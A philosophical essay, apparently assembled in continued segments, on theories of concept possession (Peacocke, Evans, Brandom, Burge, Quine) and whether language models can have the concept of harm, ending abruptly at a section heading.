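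- from p and q, to p C q
- from p C q, to p
- from p C q, to q

She must find the inferences *primitively* compelling, meaning that she doesn't derive them from other premises and need not think their correctness depends on anything else. She must also find them compelling because they have these forms. Peacocke then gives C whatever meaning makes the inferences valid, which is the ordinary truth table for "and". For a concept like red, the condition includes what the thinker is disposed to believe when she sees something red.

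On this version of the account, the thinker has to meet the condition, but stating it is the philosopher's task. The thinker therefore doesn't need to articulate a principle or know one tacitly, although Peacocke later argued that some concepts rest on implicit conceptions.

There is no agreed condition for harm. Ludwig asks whether many concepts have a true account of this form that doesn't presuppose the concept itself, and he regards conjunction as one of the most favourable cases. Harm looks much less favourable. The nurse may readily infer "it harmed her" from "it hurt her", but she withdraws the conclusion when she learns that the pain came from a vaccination. The correctness of her inference depended on something else, so the inference was not primitive.

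The student never withdraws it. The meaning that makes his inferences correct is *causes distress*, so the method oddly implies that he has a concept of causing distress, which he happens to express with the word "harm". The same would be true of a model that relied on the same proxy. To find out whether a model did, researchers would need to know which transitions are basic for it and why it makes them.

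Peacocke counts two concepts as different if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. "Whatever harms her harms her" is uninformative, but "whatever harms her leaves her worse off than she would have been" is informative enough for philosophers to dispute it. By this test, the concept of harm is distinct from the concept that the student's definition spells out, even if the definition is correct, so mastering the definition is different from having the concept of harm.

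### Evans's Generality Constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on conceptual thought. Whoever can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F", at least where the combinations make sense. Someone who can think that a burn is harmful and that a libel is expensive must also be able to think that a libel is harmful and that a burn is expensive. By this condition, a system that could represent harm only in connection with burns would not have the concept of harm.

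A thinker can meet the constraint without having any principle, stated or tacit. Meeting it is necessary for having a concept but not sufficient, since the student combines his ideas as freely as the nurse does. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp distinguishes weaker and stronger ways of meeting it. An animal meets it weakly if seeing a blue fruit would lead it to think that the fruit is blue, and more strongly if it can form new combinations of ideas without such a prompt.

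Language models can combine words into almost any grammatical sentence, but Evans's condition concerns thoughts. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which models handle the statement that A is B but not the statement that B is A. Experiments on generality have to test for such gaps even when a model's text is fluent.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom located concepts in the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. On this view, a parrot that learned to squawk "red" whenever it saw something red would still lack the concept, because it would not treat something's being scarlet as a reason to call it red, or treat "red" as ruling out "green". For Brandom, people who make a claim take on a commitment that others can ask them to justify. Having the concept of harm would mean knowing what entitles someone to say that a theft harmed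 a child, and what else that person must then accept, such as that the child has grounds for complaint. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein made a related suggestion, that having a concept might consist in appreciating its role in thought and practice.

This view requires more verbal ability than the others, since someone who has the concept must be able to offer some reasons. The nurse can say that the money was for the child's schooling and now it is gone. She doesn't have to know the governing principle, even tacitly. On Brandom's view, the norms exist in the practice before anyone puts them into words.

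Language models supply reasons on request, and often good ones, but it is less clear that they take on commitments. A person who calls an act harmful on Monday and harmless on Tuesday owes an explanation, but a model can do the same in two separate conversations with nothing to connect them. And if the reasons a model offers play no part in its judgments, it is at best imitating the practice of giving reasons.

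### Partial understanding and the arthritis case

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient who knows a fair amount about arthritis. He has had it for years, finds it worse in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and thinks it better to have than cancer of the liver. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

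Burge then imagines that the man has the same physical history, feels the same pains and hears the same words, but lives in a community where people also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that the man has no beliefs about arthritis there, because his word doesn't mean arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. The man is the same on the inside in both situations, but he thinks different thoughts because the people around him use the word differently. This position is *social externalism*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines as the view that the contents of beliefs and other attitudes depend essentially on the norms of the thinker's social environment.

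If Burge is right, the patient has the concept of arthritis despite misunderstanding it, so having a concept can't require a correct principle, whether stated or tacit. Greenberg (2007) writes in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that Burge has convinced most philosophers that people can have thoughts involving concepts they have not mastered. The student would then have the concept of harm after all, but without grasping it, because distress would still guide his verdicts.

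Some critics reply that the patient has a different concept, one that fits his misunderstanding. Peacocke's method led to the same kind of answer about the student. *Incorrect understanding and concept possession* (2004) defends Burge by arguing that no such concept exists. The patient's reaction to his doctor also favours Burge, because he accepts that he was wrong about arthritis instead of protesting that he had been talking about something else.

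Philosophers often explain cases like this by *deference*, a non-expert's intention or disposition to use a word as the experts do. The patient could have found the correct meaning in any dictionary. Deference works less well for harm, because the experts are philosophers, and they disagree about the golf clubs. Deference might still tie the student's thoughts to harm, but it can't supply an answer that the community doesn't have. Greenberg thinks deference leaves some cases unexplained, and proposes that a belief involves a concept when the thinker is answerable to the standard associated with it. That suits harm better, since a person can be answerable to a standard that no expert has stated.

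### Whether a language model can defer

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) discusses an undemanding account of deference from Mandelkern and Linzen. On this account, a speaker uses a word with its usual meaning if she acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it that way, even if she knows nothing else about what it refers to. A model trained on human text seems to meet this condition, because the text has a history of meaningful use.

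Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not articulate it, and they know of no clear argument that language models lack it.

On a more demanding test, a system defers if it is disposed to change how it applies a concept when it learns that experts apply it differently. Language models often change a verdict when a user objects. But a model that gave way to every objection, including a user's insistence that vaccinations harm children, would be following whoever spoke last rather than deferring to experts, as Burge's patient did in accepting a doctor's correction. A correction may also have no effect beyond the conversation,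 because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

Training repeatedly adjusts a network to fit human usage, but that alone does not amount to deference. An engineer who recalibrates a thermostat does not make it defer to her. A child does defer when her parents correct her, apparently because she takes the correction to bear on whether she was right. A model would provide comparable evidence of deference if it accepted good corrections, resisted bad ones and applied the good ones to related cases.

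### The argument from function

Deference can give a system a share in other people's concepts only if the system is able to have concepts at all. One argument makes this depend on what the system is for. It starts from the idea that to represent something is to have the function of carrying information about it, and it runs as follows:

1. The parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole.
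2. They therefore represent whatever the system needs to keep track of in order to do its job.
3. If the job depends on facts about rashes, the system can represent rashes. If it depends only on facts about words, the system can represent only words.

A medical triage chatbot has the task of working out what is wrong with a patient and recommending what to do. Although it receives only text, its success tends to depend on whether it accurately represents things like a red patch on the patient's calf. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model it introduced in 2020, to predict the next word, which apparently required only information about words and the sequences they occur in. According to the argument, GPT-3 could therefore represent the word "harm" but not harm itself.

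One objection is that GPT-3 knew things about the world, since it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly on a trivia test that gave it no useful context. The reply is that true sentences tend to be common, so a system that tracks which sentences are common will often give true answers. It will also repeat common misconceptions, as one would expect GPT-3 to do.

Another objection is that language models have a function that involves the world, because people use them to find out about it. The reply is that a thing's *proper function*, which is what its makers meant it to do when they shaped it, differs from the uses people find for it later. A hammer can hold a door open, for example, but nobody designed it to. On this view, only proper functions fix what a system represents, because only they explain why it has the parts it has.

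A chatbot with the right function still needs representations that combine freely, as Evans required, but nothing rules out its having them. Its lack of senses also does not obviously keep it from sharing human concepts by deference. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, understood English well enough to write books, and it would be strange to deny that she understood "red". Some philosophers think that concepts such as pain are available only to those who have had the experience. Even if they are right, it would not follow that the concept of harm is unavailable to a chatbot, because someone can be harmed without feeling anything, as the child was by the theft.

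The argument's weakest step is inferring what GPT-3 could represent from its function. Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves, and it kept track of the board because that helped it predict them. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules of Othello are themselves a kind of grammar, so we may not learn much from the game about representing the physical world. They also cite Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that probes can recover the locations of places from the activations of Llama-2 models trained only on text. A defender of the argument can say that such states have the function of predicting words and merely correlate with places. But natural selection favors only what aids reproduction, and animals still represent food and predators. If animals can represent these things because doing so helps them reproduce, a text predictor might represent harm because doing so helps it predict what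 people write.

### What later training does to the contrast

In the argument, chatbots and language models are different kinds of system, but developers made the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude by training language models further. By the argument's own definition, a thing can get a proper function from how someone modifies it as well as from how it was first made. Training a text predictor to give good medical advice, or to refuse requests that would lead to harm, could therefore give it a function that concerns the world.

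Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree. They describe fine-tuning as more of the same training on specialised data, sometimes with people deciding which completion is "correct", and conclude that language models learn to predict tokens throughout training. This is a fair description of training on sample answers, but it fits training on ratings less well, because the model then writes its own answers and there may be no existing text whose next word it has to match. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise note that post-training adds other rewards.

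Later training weakens the contrast but leaves open which function the model acquires. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid harm, but if raters mark down answers for alarming words, training may favour answers without them. If function depends on the makers' intentions, the model's function is to avoid harm, whereas if it depends on what training selected, the function may be to avoid whatever raters mark down. Even on the first theory, a system can perform its function badly, as a diseased eye does. A model could therefore represent harm because that was the purpose of its training and still be misled by a proxy for it.

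### Whether model outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and language models cannot have those intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "that would be harmful" has not said anything about harm.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to mean that. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. The same sounds and marks could belong to infinitely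 many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect them with one set of conventions. For this, Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal and a thought involving it that explains why she spoke. She does not have to be able to articulate an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case for the second premise on how language models work. Models divide text into tokens that often don't match the meaningful units of a language, and then learn statistical relations between those tokens. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as language. They add that "bat" has the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the writer intended. That is true only of the vector a model starts with. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer updates a word's vector using the words before it, so "bat" can end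 up with different vectors after a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. The more general worry remains, because someone could still interpret any set of vectors in many ways.

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists reply that meaning doesn't depend on intentions of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen's undemanding version of deference is one example. Cappelen and Dever hold that a system's term can refer to the dominant causal source of the information associated with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this account can assign the wrong referent to a name that many people share. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer were the dominant source for the name, then on this account it would refer to the boxer even when a model was telling another Muhammad his credit score.

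Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning can come from a term's role in relation to other terms, which is most plausible for logical words. On this view, a model that followed the inference rules for "and" would mean *and* by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate fits the same pattern, though its ones and zeros may stand for nothing more than high and low voltage. The rules amount to conjunction only if the things they connect already have content. This is a problem for any account that treats roles inside a single system as enough for meaning. Brandom can answer that his roles belong to a community that holds speakers to their claims, but then the model has to participate in that community.

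Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to copying devices. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier has no intentions, and a model's output might similarly inherit meaning from its training text. They claim that models preserve intelligibility because the models are causally sensitive to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye test this claim by imagining a community whose language has the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. If the training text were otherwise the same, the model would plausibly end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs, so it cannot be sensitive to meaning.

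That is a good objection to Lederman and Mahowald, but it doesn't show that the outputs mean nothing. Burge's patient was also internally the same in both communities, and Burge concluded that his thoughts differed because of the people around him. An externalist can say the same about the two models.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from language models. On their account, readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and this pretence gives it an *ersatz meaning* that often leads them to true beliefs.

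The dispute could show that models lack the concept of harm, but it could not show that they have it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, models lack the concepts behind ordinary speech, and so presumably the concept of harm. If their opponents are right, a model's sentence "that would be harmful" is about harm. But the same sentence in a photocopied book is also about harm, and a photocopier has no concepts. Whether the model has any concepts would still depend on what produced the sentence.

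| Account | What having the concept of harm requires | Consequence for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Simpler concepts combined into necessary and sufficient conditions | A system needs a tacit definition but need not state it |
| Prototype | Weighted features and a threshold | A system can qualify without a principle that anyone could usefully state |
| Exemplar | Remembered cases and a way of comparing them | No governing principle is necessary |
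| Theory theory | A place for harm in a mental theory of how lives go | A tacit theory is necessary, and systems with different theories may not share the concept |
| Fodor | A symbol locked to the property of being harmful | No principle is necessary, but a symbol locked to a proxy is not a concept of harm |
| Peacocke (1992) | Making the right transitions in thought, for the right reason | No articulation is necessary, and a system that relies on a proxy may have a different concept |
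| Evans | Free recombination with other concepts | A necessary condition only, which a system can meet without a principle |
| Sellars and Brandom | Taking part in giving and asking for reasons about harm | A system must give some reasons but need not state the governing principle |
| Burge | Using a public concept under the community's norms | Partial understanding can be enough, so a system might possess the concept without grasping it |
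| Argument from function | A job whose success depends on facts about harm | The aims of later training matter, and a pure text predictor may not qualify |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye, on meaning | Implicit intentions and concepts behind the words | Language models' statements about harm are not really about harm |

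## The argument that concept users tacitly know a principle

In *A Study of Concepts*, Peacocke described what it takes to have the concept expressed by "and", and his description didn't attribute knowledge of a principle to anyone. Six years later, in "Implicit Conceptions, Understanding and Rationality", he argued that some concepts do require such knowledge. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), the paper appeared in the 1998 volume of *Philosophical Issues*. The volume also included replies from Josefa Toribio, Stephen Schiffer, Georges Rey and Eric Margolis, and another paper by Peacocke.

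### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. People who have a concept can apply it to cases unlike any they have met, and they do so rationally, not by reflex or guesswork.
2. They can also come to accept new general principles involving the concept, again rationally, even when these do not follow from principles they already accepted.
3. Their understanding of the concept explains both abilities.
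4. The best account of that understanding is that they have an implicit conception, an internal state whose content fixes what the concept applies to.

The word "or" shows why new principles matter. Suppose a child's grasp of "or" consisted only of being ready to infer an "or" sentence from either of its parts, as in "The key is in the drawer, so it is in the drawer or the coat." Those inferences would never lead from a truth to a falsehood even if every "or" sentence were true, so they don't imply that an "or" sentence is false when both parts are false. Yet a child who imagines the key in neither place will call the sentence false, and with a little thought she may accept the general principle.

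A defender of Peacocke's earlier account could add another inference to the child's list, but would then have to explain why these inferences belong together. A tacit principle would explain this, because all of the inferences follow if the child tacitly knows that an "or" sentence is true when at least one part is true and false otherwise. A review of *Truly Understood* (2008) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Peacocke gives special weight to the ability to recognise newly formulated principles as valid.

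### Limits and chairs

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed the calculus in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had defined a limit in the modern way. Take the slope of the curve y = x² at x = 3. Over a small step h, the average slope is ((3 + h)² − 9)/h, which equals 6 + h. As h shrinks towards zero, the average slope approaches 6. Newton and Leibniz could get such answers right, but neither gave the definition that mathematicians settled on in the nineteenth century:

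f(h) has the limit L as h approaches 0 if and only if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that |f(h) − L| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ.

In other words, f(h) is as close to L as we like whenever h is close enough to zero. For the slope, f(h) − 6 = h, so δ = ε always works and the limit is 6. The limit is not 6.001, because f(h) differs from 6.001 by more than 0.0005 whenever h is less than 0.0005 from zero, so no δ works for ε = 0.0005.

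The definition didn't follow from anything Newton or Leibniz had explicitly accepted, but it agrees with their results, and later mathematicians recognised it as correct. On Peacocke's view, the two men already had the concept of a limit, and an implicit conception with roughly the same content as the definition guided their work.

Alternatively, the nineteenth century may have replaced a rough concept with a sharper one. And in the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson showed how to do calculus rigorously with infinitely small numbers, which are closer to what Leibniz had in mind. In Robinson's terms, L is the limit if f(h) is infinitely close to L for every infinitely small h other than zero. For ordinary functions the two definitions agree on every case, so no list of correct answers could show which of them Leibniz tacitly knew. Saying that he knew one of them is a claim about his thinking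 as well as his answers.

The concept of a chair is a more ordinary example. Someone might define a chair as a seat for one person with legs and a back, then think of the chairs on a ski lift, which hang from a cable. She still considers them chairs and removes legs from the definition. Nobody has told her anything new about ski lifts, so she seems to have corrected her definition using something she already knew. That knowledge could be a tacit principle, but it could also be a prototype, or a memory of many chairs that ski-lift chairs resemble. Her definition is still unfinished, since a beanbag chair has no separate back. The example supports the claim that people know more about chairs than they can state, but it supports the claim that this knowledge is a principle much less than the example of limits does.

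### Working back from verdicts to a principle

If an implicit conception guides someone's verdicts, she can try to recover its content from them. She proposes a general statement, tests it against cases as philosophers do with definitions of harm, and revises it when she disagrees with the result. Her statement is a hypothesis about herself, much like a linguist's hypothesis about a speaker, and it can be wrong. *The Implicit Conception of Implicit Conceptions*, Toribio's reply to Peacocke, summarizes his idea as the view that these conceptions are implicit in what the thinker does, and that we discover them by treating her practice as having a certain content.

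A concept user may be unable to state a principle because she lacks the vocabulary. The modern definition of a limit depends on the order of "for every" and "there is", and Newton had no notation for tracking that order. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, gives an example from English grammar. One standard reference work has 156 pages on the subjunctive, though ordinary speakers use it without any of this theory. Waights Hickman accepts that speakers may know principles of their language and still not recognise a correct formulation of them.

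That concession is awkward for Peacocke's argument, which relies on people recognising new principles as correct. It would be one-sided to count recognition as evidence that someone tacitly knew a principle but never count failure to recognise it as evidence against, so Peacocke needs to explain when we should expect recognition. If a competent speaker rejected a short principle about "or" after careful thought, we would have a reason to doubt that she tacitly knew it. Her rejection of a 156-page account of the subjunctive would not give us the same reason, because the account is too long for us to expect her to recognise it as correct.

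Verdicts can also be wrong. Trafford (2013), in *Inference and Rational Commitment*, discusses the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. People regularly judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which is impossible. Philosophers often set such errors aside by distinguishing a person's competence from her performance, which suffers from distraction and limited memory. Trafford objects that when an error is systematic, it is hard to say why we should credit the person with a competence she doesn't display rather than a different one that she does.

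Suppose a nurse is trying to work out the principle behind her judgments of harm, and she consistently treats a loss caused by withholding something as less harmful than the same loss caused by an action. That distinction might be part of her implicit conception of harm, or it might be a bias that interferes with it. If she can dismiss any judgment that doesn't fit as a mistake, she can confirm almost any principle. Reflection can also change her judgments. In the study by Cushman and colleagues, some people noticed that physical contact had influenced their judgments and then rejected that influence. The principle someone accepts after reflecting may therefore be an improvement on the one that originally guided her.

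### Whether the principle explains anything

Any consistent set of verdicts fits some principle, so attributing a tacit principle might only redescribe the verdicts. A falling stone's motion fits a law, but the stone doesn't know the law. For the nurse's tacit principle to explain her verdicts, she must have a state with that principle as its content, and the state must help cause the verdicts.

Toribio doubts that the explanation needs such a state in addition to the thinker's practice. She argues that practical inferences underlie a person's reliable responses, and that this pattern of inference is itself the implicit conception. The nurse's implicit conception of harm would then consist in things such as asking what the child has lost and discounting the screams once she hears about the vaccine. Peacocke had presented implicit conceptions as a reason to go beyond theories that explain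 concepts by their role in a person's thinking. If Toribio is right, implicit conceptions are compatible with those theories.

In *Truly Understood*, Peacocke suggests that a theory of a concept could require *sub-personal* states to explain how a person applies it. These states would belong to some system within the person, who need not be aware of them, and would realise the implicit conception. The claim is more than a redescription, since psychologists could look for the states and fail to find them. But the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the proposal programmatic, and notes that psychologists would then discover only which states can play the role, not why anyone needs a state in that role to have the concept.

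*Posséder un concept selon Peacocke*, a critical 2001 article, doubts that implicit conceptions are psychologically real. Laurence and Margolis (2003) give a related reason for caution. In *Concepts and conceptual analysis*, they reject the philosopher Frank Jackson's claim that analysing concepts helps explain how people categorise things and understand one another, although they think the intuitions philosophers rely on may still be important. People's verdicts about chairs or harm can be good evidence of something other than a hidden definition.

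The inference to the best explanation is therefore the weakest step in the argument. It is most convincing for limits and for "or", where a short principle accounts for everything a competent person does. For "chair", a prototype explains what people do about as well as a principle does.

Peacocke also wants to explain why people's verdicts are *rational*, and a hidden cause might not explain that. Waights Hickman distinguishes knowledge that a person cannot put into words but can still use as a reason from information in a system that the person's reasoning cannot access. She calls only the second "tacit", which is narrower than the usual meaning. She takes the contrast from Gareth Evans, who held that speakers use their knowledge of the rules of meaning only to speak and understand. She disagrees with him about meaning, but the contrast is still useful.

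The nurse uses what she knows about harm in many ways, such as deciding which patient to see first, warning a family about a medicine, and judging whether to report a colleague. If she were malicious, the same knowledge would help her hurt people. A principle confined to a system that only labelled acts as harmful or harmless might cause all her verdicts. But she would experience them as hunches, and it is hard to see how the principle would make them rational.

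### Rules of reference

Peacocke's later theory, in *Truly Understood*, treats these principles as *rules of reference*. He holds that each concept has a rule that determines what it refers to, and that having the concept requires tacit knowledge of that rule. The rule, together with facts about the world, explains which judgements and inferences are reasonable for anyone using the concept.

The invented word "tonk" shows why Peacocke brings in truth and reference. The logician Arthur Prior defined it by two inferences. From any sentence A, one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", one may infer B. A person who accepted both could go from "Snow is white" to "Snow is white tonk the moon is cheese", and then to "The moon is cheese". As Trafford explains, Peacocke rules out "tonk" because no way of assigning truth and falsity to "tonk" sentences would make both inferences preserve truth.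 Inferences give a word a meaning only if they preserve truth, so an account of concepts that lists inferences needs truth to decide which lists are acceptable.

Suppose the counterfactual account gives the rule of reference for harm. That rule, together with the fact that an unvaccinated child may catch measles, explains why the nurse should withdraw "it harmed her" when she learns that the pain came from a vaccination. She doesn't need a separate rule about vaccinations. A list of the inferences she makes would not explain why she ought to make them.

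Some of Peacocke's rules are less informative than a definition. He proposes that to have the concept *oval*, a thinker must tacitly know that being oval is having the same shape as things of a certain sort, which she can recognise by sight. To have the concept of pain, she must tacitly know that for someone else to be in pain is for that person to be a subject like her and in the same state she is in when she is in pain. The reviewer points out that "same state" here has to mean "same conscious state", and asks why a theory that assumes so much shouldn't simply assume the concept of pain too.

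A rule for harm might have the same form. Perhaps to be harmed is to suffer something of the same kind as people suffer in burnings, thefts and betrayals. The nurse could know this tacitly, and it would help explain how she judges new cases, provided she can tell what counts as the same kind. But a philosopher who got her to state the rule would be disappointed, because it doesn't specify what the examples have in common.

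### Using a principle without already having the concept

A thinker who tacitly knows a principle must also have the concepts it contains. Trafford raises this problem for "and", whose rule is that "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. The rule contains "and", so a thinker who had to know it before she could understand "and" could never come to understand either. A principle of harm may avoid the word "harm", but it will still contain concepts such as *better off*. If these rest on further tacit principles, those principles contain concepts too, and the series has to end with concepts that people possess in some other way.

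In 1992, Peacocke hoped to say what it takes to have a concept without assuming that the thinker already has it. He has since given up this requirement. He answers the charge of circularity by arguing that we can still test a claim about someone's implicit conception, because we can use our own mastery of the concept to imagine what a person with that conception would think in a given situation. For example, if a philosopher claims that the implicit conception of a chair includes legs, anyone who understands "chair" can see that people with this conception would not count a ski-lift chair as a chair.

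The reviewer accepts this but thinks it hides a change of subject. If having a concept requires tacit knowledge of its rule of reference, and nobody can have this knowledge without having the concept, then tacitly knowing the rule is trivially necessary and sufficient for having the concept. It no longer explains what makes it true that someone has the concept. Peacocke's theory can still explain a great deal about people who have the concept, such as why they find certain inferences reasonable. But someone who wanted to know whether an unfamiliar creature had the concept of harm would learn from the theory only that the creature must tacitly know the rule for harm, and would still need a way to find out whether it did.

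The circularity is less of a problem if the principle belongs to a sub-personal system. A child's visual system may use information about edges before the child has the concept of an edge. Similarly, a system inside the nurse might represent something like losses of well-being without requiring her to think about well-being. Peacocke allows some flexibility here, since the content of an implicit conception need not mention truth or reference. But the further the principle is from anything the nurse can think, the harder it is to credit her with knowing it.

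### Giving up a principle and keeping the concept

People accept new principles about their concepts, but they also abandon old ones, usually without seeming to lose the concept. Truth is an example. Almost everyone accepts that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says they are. But this principle implies that "This sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true. Logicians have responded by restricting the principle in various ways, and they still have the concept of truth even though they disagree about which restriction is right.

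Trafford uses the word "true" to argue against Peacocke's requirement that the inferences behind a concept preserve truth. The usual inferences for "true" lead to contradiction, at least in classical logic, so under this requirement "true" should be as meaningless as "tonk", an invented connective whose rules allow any statement to be inferred from any other. Since "true" plainly has a meaning, Trafford concludes that the conditions for possessing a concept don't determine what it means.

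A defender of implicit conceptions can often reply that people have only abandoned a bad statement of the principle. When someone drops "has legs" from her definition of a chair, her implicit conception stays the same and explains why she accepted the correction. The same may be true of the nurse who tries two definitions of harm and rejects both. This reply works less well for the concept of truth, because people's verdicts conflict with one another and there is no agreed replacement principle that they could have known all along.

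The reply is also harder to defend when the student abandons the principle that guided his judgments. Suppose a teacher discusses the vaccination and secret theft cases with him, and the student stops treating distress as decisive. If "harmful if somebody shows distress" was his implicit conception, then by Peacocke's standard his old concept was never the concept of harm, and he has exchanged it for another. Yet he would say that he used to be wrong about harm, just as Burge's patient admitted that he had been wrong about arthritis. The alternative is to say that he had a better implicit conception all along, and that the rule about distress was a mistaken belief that interfered with it.

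Choosing between these descriptions requires separating the principles that make up a concept from ordinary beliefs about what falls under it. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* calls that distinction dubious. Still, how the student comes to change his mind provides some evidence. If he does so as soon as someone describes the theft carefully, without giving him new information or an authority to follow, then something in him plausibly already favoured the right answer. If he gives way only because the teacher insists, he may just be learning a new rule.

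### Harm

Peacocke has written about morality, but harm is far from his clearest examples. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a German sketch of moral rationalism from 2001, "Moral Rationalism" from 2004 and an expanded version from 2006. The position is part of a more general rationalism, which the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2004 book, *The Realm of Reason*, explains. On this view, the correct conditions for being entitled to a belief hold a priori, meaning independently of experience, and facts about conventions, social relations or brains do not explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* describes a familiar moral version, that people can know the fundamental principles of morality a priori.

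These claims are about how people can be justified in accepting a moral principle, and they don't imply that a principle of harm already guides everyone who recognises harm. Applying the 1998 argument to harm means extending it, and some of its premises hold up better than others.

The nurse clearly judges new cases, and does so rationally, since she changes her verdict when she learns a relevant fact and can say why it matters. She can also come to accept new principles. She might never have considered whether harming someone requires leaving them worse off than before. If she heard about the boy whose mother gave him a drug to stop his recovery, she would probably use her understanding of harm to decide that it doesn't. But this is a small principle, and it rules out one account of harm without establishing another. Nobody has yet produced a definition of harm that other people recognise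 as what they meant all along, as mathematicians did for limits.

Disagreement about cases is a further obstacle. If everyone who has the concept of harm tacitly knows the same principle, and it fixes every case, then people who disagree about whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs cannot all be applying it correctly. If their principles differ, they may not share a concept. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* raises a general objection of this sort, that Peacocke's account violates the requirement that different people be able to share concepts. The remaining possibility is that they share a principle that leaves some cases open. That seems the most reasonable view of harm, but it weakens the claim that an implicit conception fixes what the concept applies to.

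In Peacocke's account, the content of an implicit conception sets the standard of correctness for the concept, and the state with that content is also supposed to be the operative rule behind the thinker's verdicts. Verdicts can therefore depart from the standard only when something interferes with the rule. This is plausible for "or", because mistakes are rare and have obvious causes. But people's verdicts about harm respond to tears, contact and intentions, and there may be so much interference that little evidence of an undisturbed rule remains.

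### What the argument asks of a learned system

If Peacocke is right about harm, a language model could have the concept without being able to state any principle. It would need an internal state that explained its verdicts and whose content fixed what counted as harm. A model that judged every test case correctly through thousands of unrelated associations would not qualify. When a network's states count as tacit knowledge is a separate problem, which the theory of reference doesn't solve.

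Accepting a principle once it is stated is strong evidence of tacit knowledge in people, but weak evidence in language models. When mathematicians recognise a new definition as correct, or a child accepts the principle about "or", it suggests that they were already guided by something like it. A language model may accept a definition of harm only because people endorsed it in the training text, in which case its acceptance would not be evidence about the state that produces its verdicts. It would be better evidence if the model used its own verdicts to formulate a principle that nobody had published, and that principle correctly predicted further verdicts.

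If Peacocke is right that having the concept of pain requires knowing that others are in the state one is in oneself when in pain, a system that has never been in pain cannot have the concept in that way. It might still have the broader concept of harm, but it would not understand part of what makes burns and beatings harmful.

Under the requirement of rationality, the state should also do more than trigger refusals. Information about harm that helped a model plan, advise and explain how to improve a situation would be closer to what the nurse has than information that only blocked certain requests. On Toribio's account, the pattern of practical inference is itself the implicit conception. A model that made the right transitions between harm, loss, blame and repair would therefore already have it, and researchers would look for those transitions because there would be no further state to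 find.

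## When a network can be said to know a rule tacitly

Peacocke's argument requires an internal state that has a principle as its content and helps to produce verdicts. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky suggested that speakers have such states for grammar. On his view, they tacitly know rules that guide how they build sentences, although most speakers can't state them. The philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules can fit the same speech. If a speaker can't state any of them, it is unclear what makes one set the one that guides her. Anyone who thinks that a neural network tacitly knows a rule about harm has to explain what makes that rule, rather than another that fits the same verdicts, the one that guides the network.

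### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Quine distinguished fitting a rule from being guided by it in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule describes it correctly. Quine thought a rule guides someone's behaviour only if she knows the rule and can state it. A Danish schoolboy who learns English from a grammar book may be guided by its rules, whereas the speech of a native speaker who has never opened one only fits them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares the native speaker to a cyclist whose movements fit a complicated set of equations that she doesn't need to know.

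Chomsky wanted a kind of rule that guides people who can't state it. Quine objected that two grammars may allow exactly the same sentences, and then nothing a speaker says will favour either. New cases can sometimes show which rule is being followed. In an example from Budding, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might go by the ears (pointy or floppy) or the pupils (slitted or round), and its label for a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which. But new cases can't separate two rules that give the same answer in every possible case, and Kripke's sceptical argument about rule-following raises doubts about which rule is being followed even when the rules differ.

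According to King's *Quine and Chomsky*, most philosophers think that Chomsky answered Quine adequately. King disagrees, but thinks that linguists can accept Quine's criticisms without giving up Chomsky's kind of grammar. Gareth Evans gave a different answer by looking for evidence in how people learn and lose an ability, as well as in how they exercise it.

### Evans's hundred sentences

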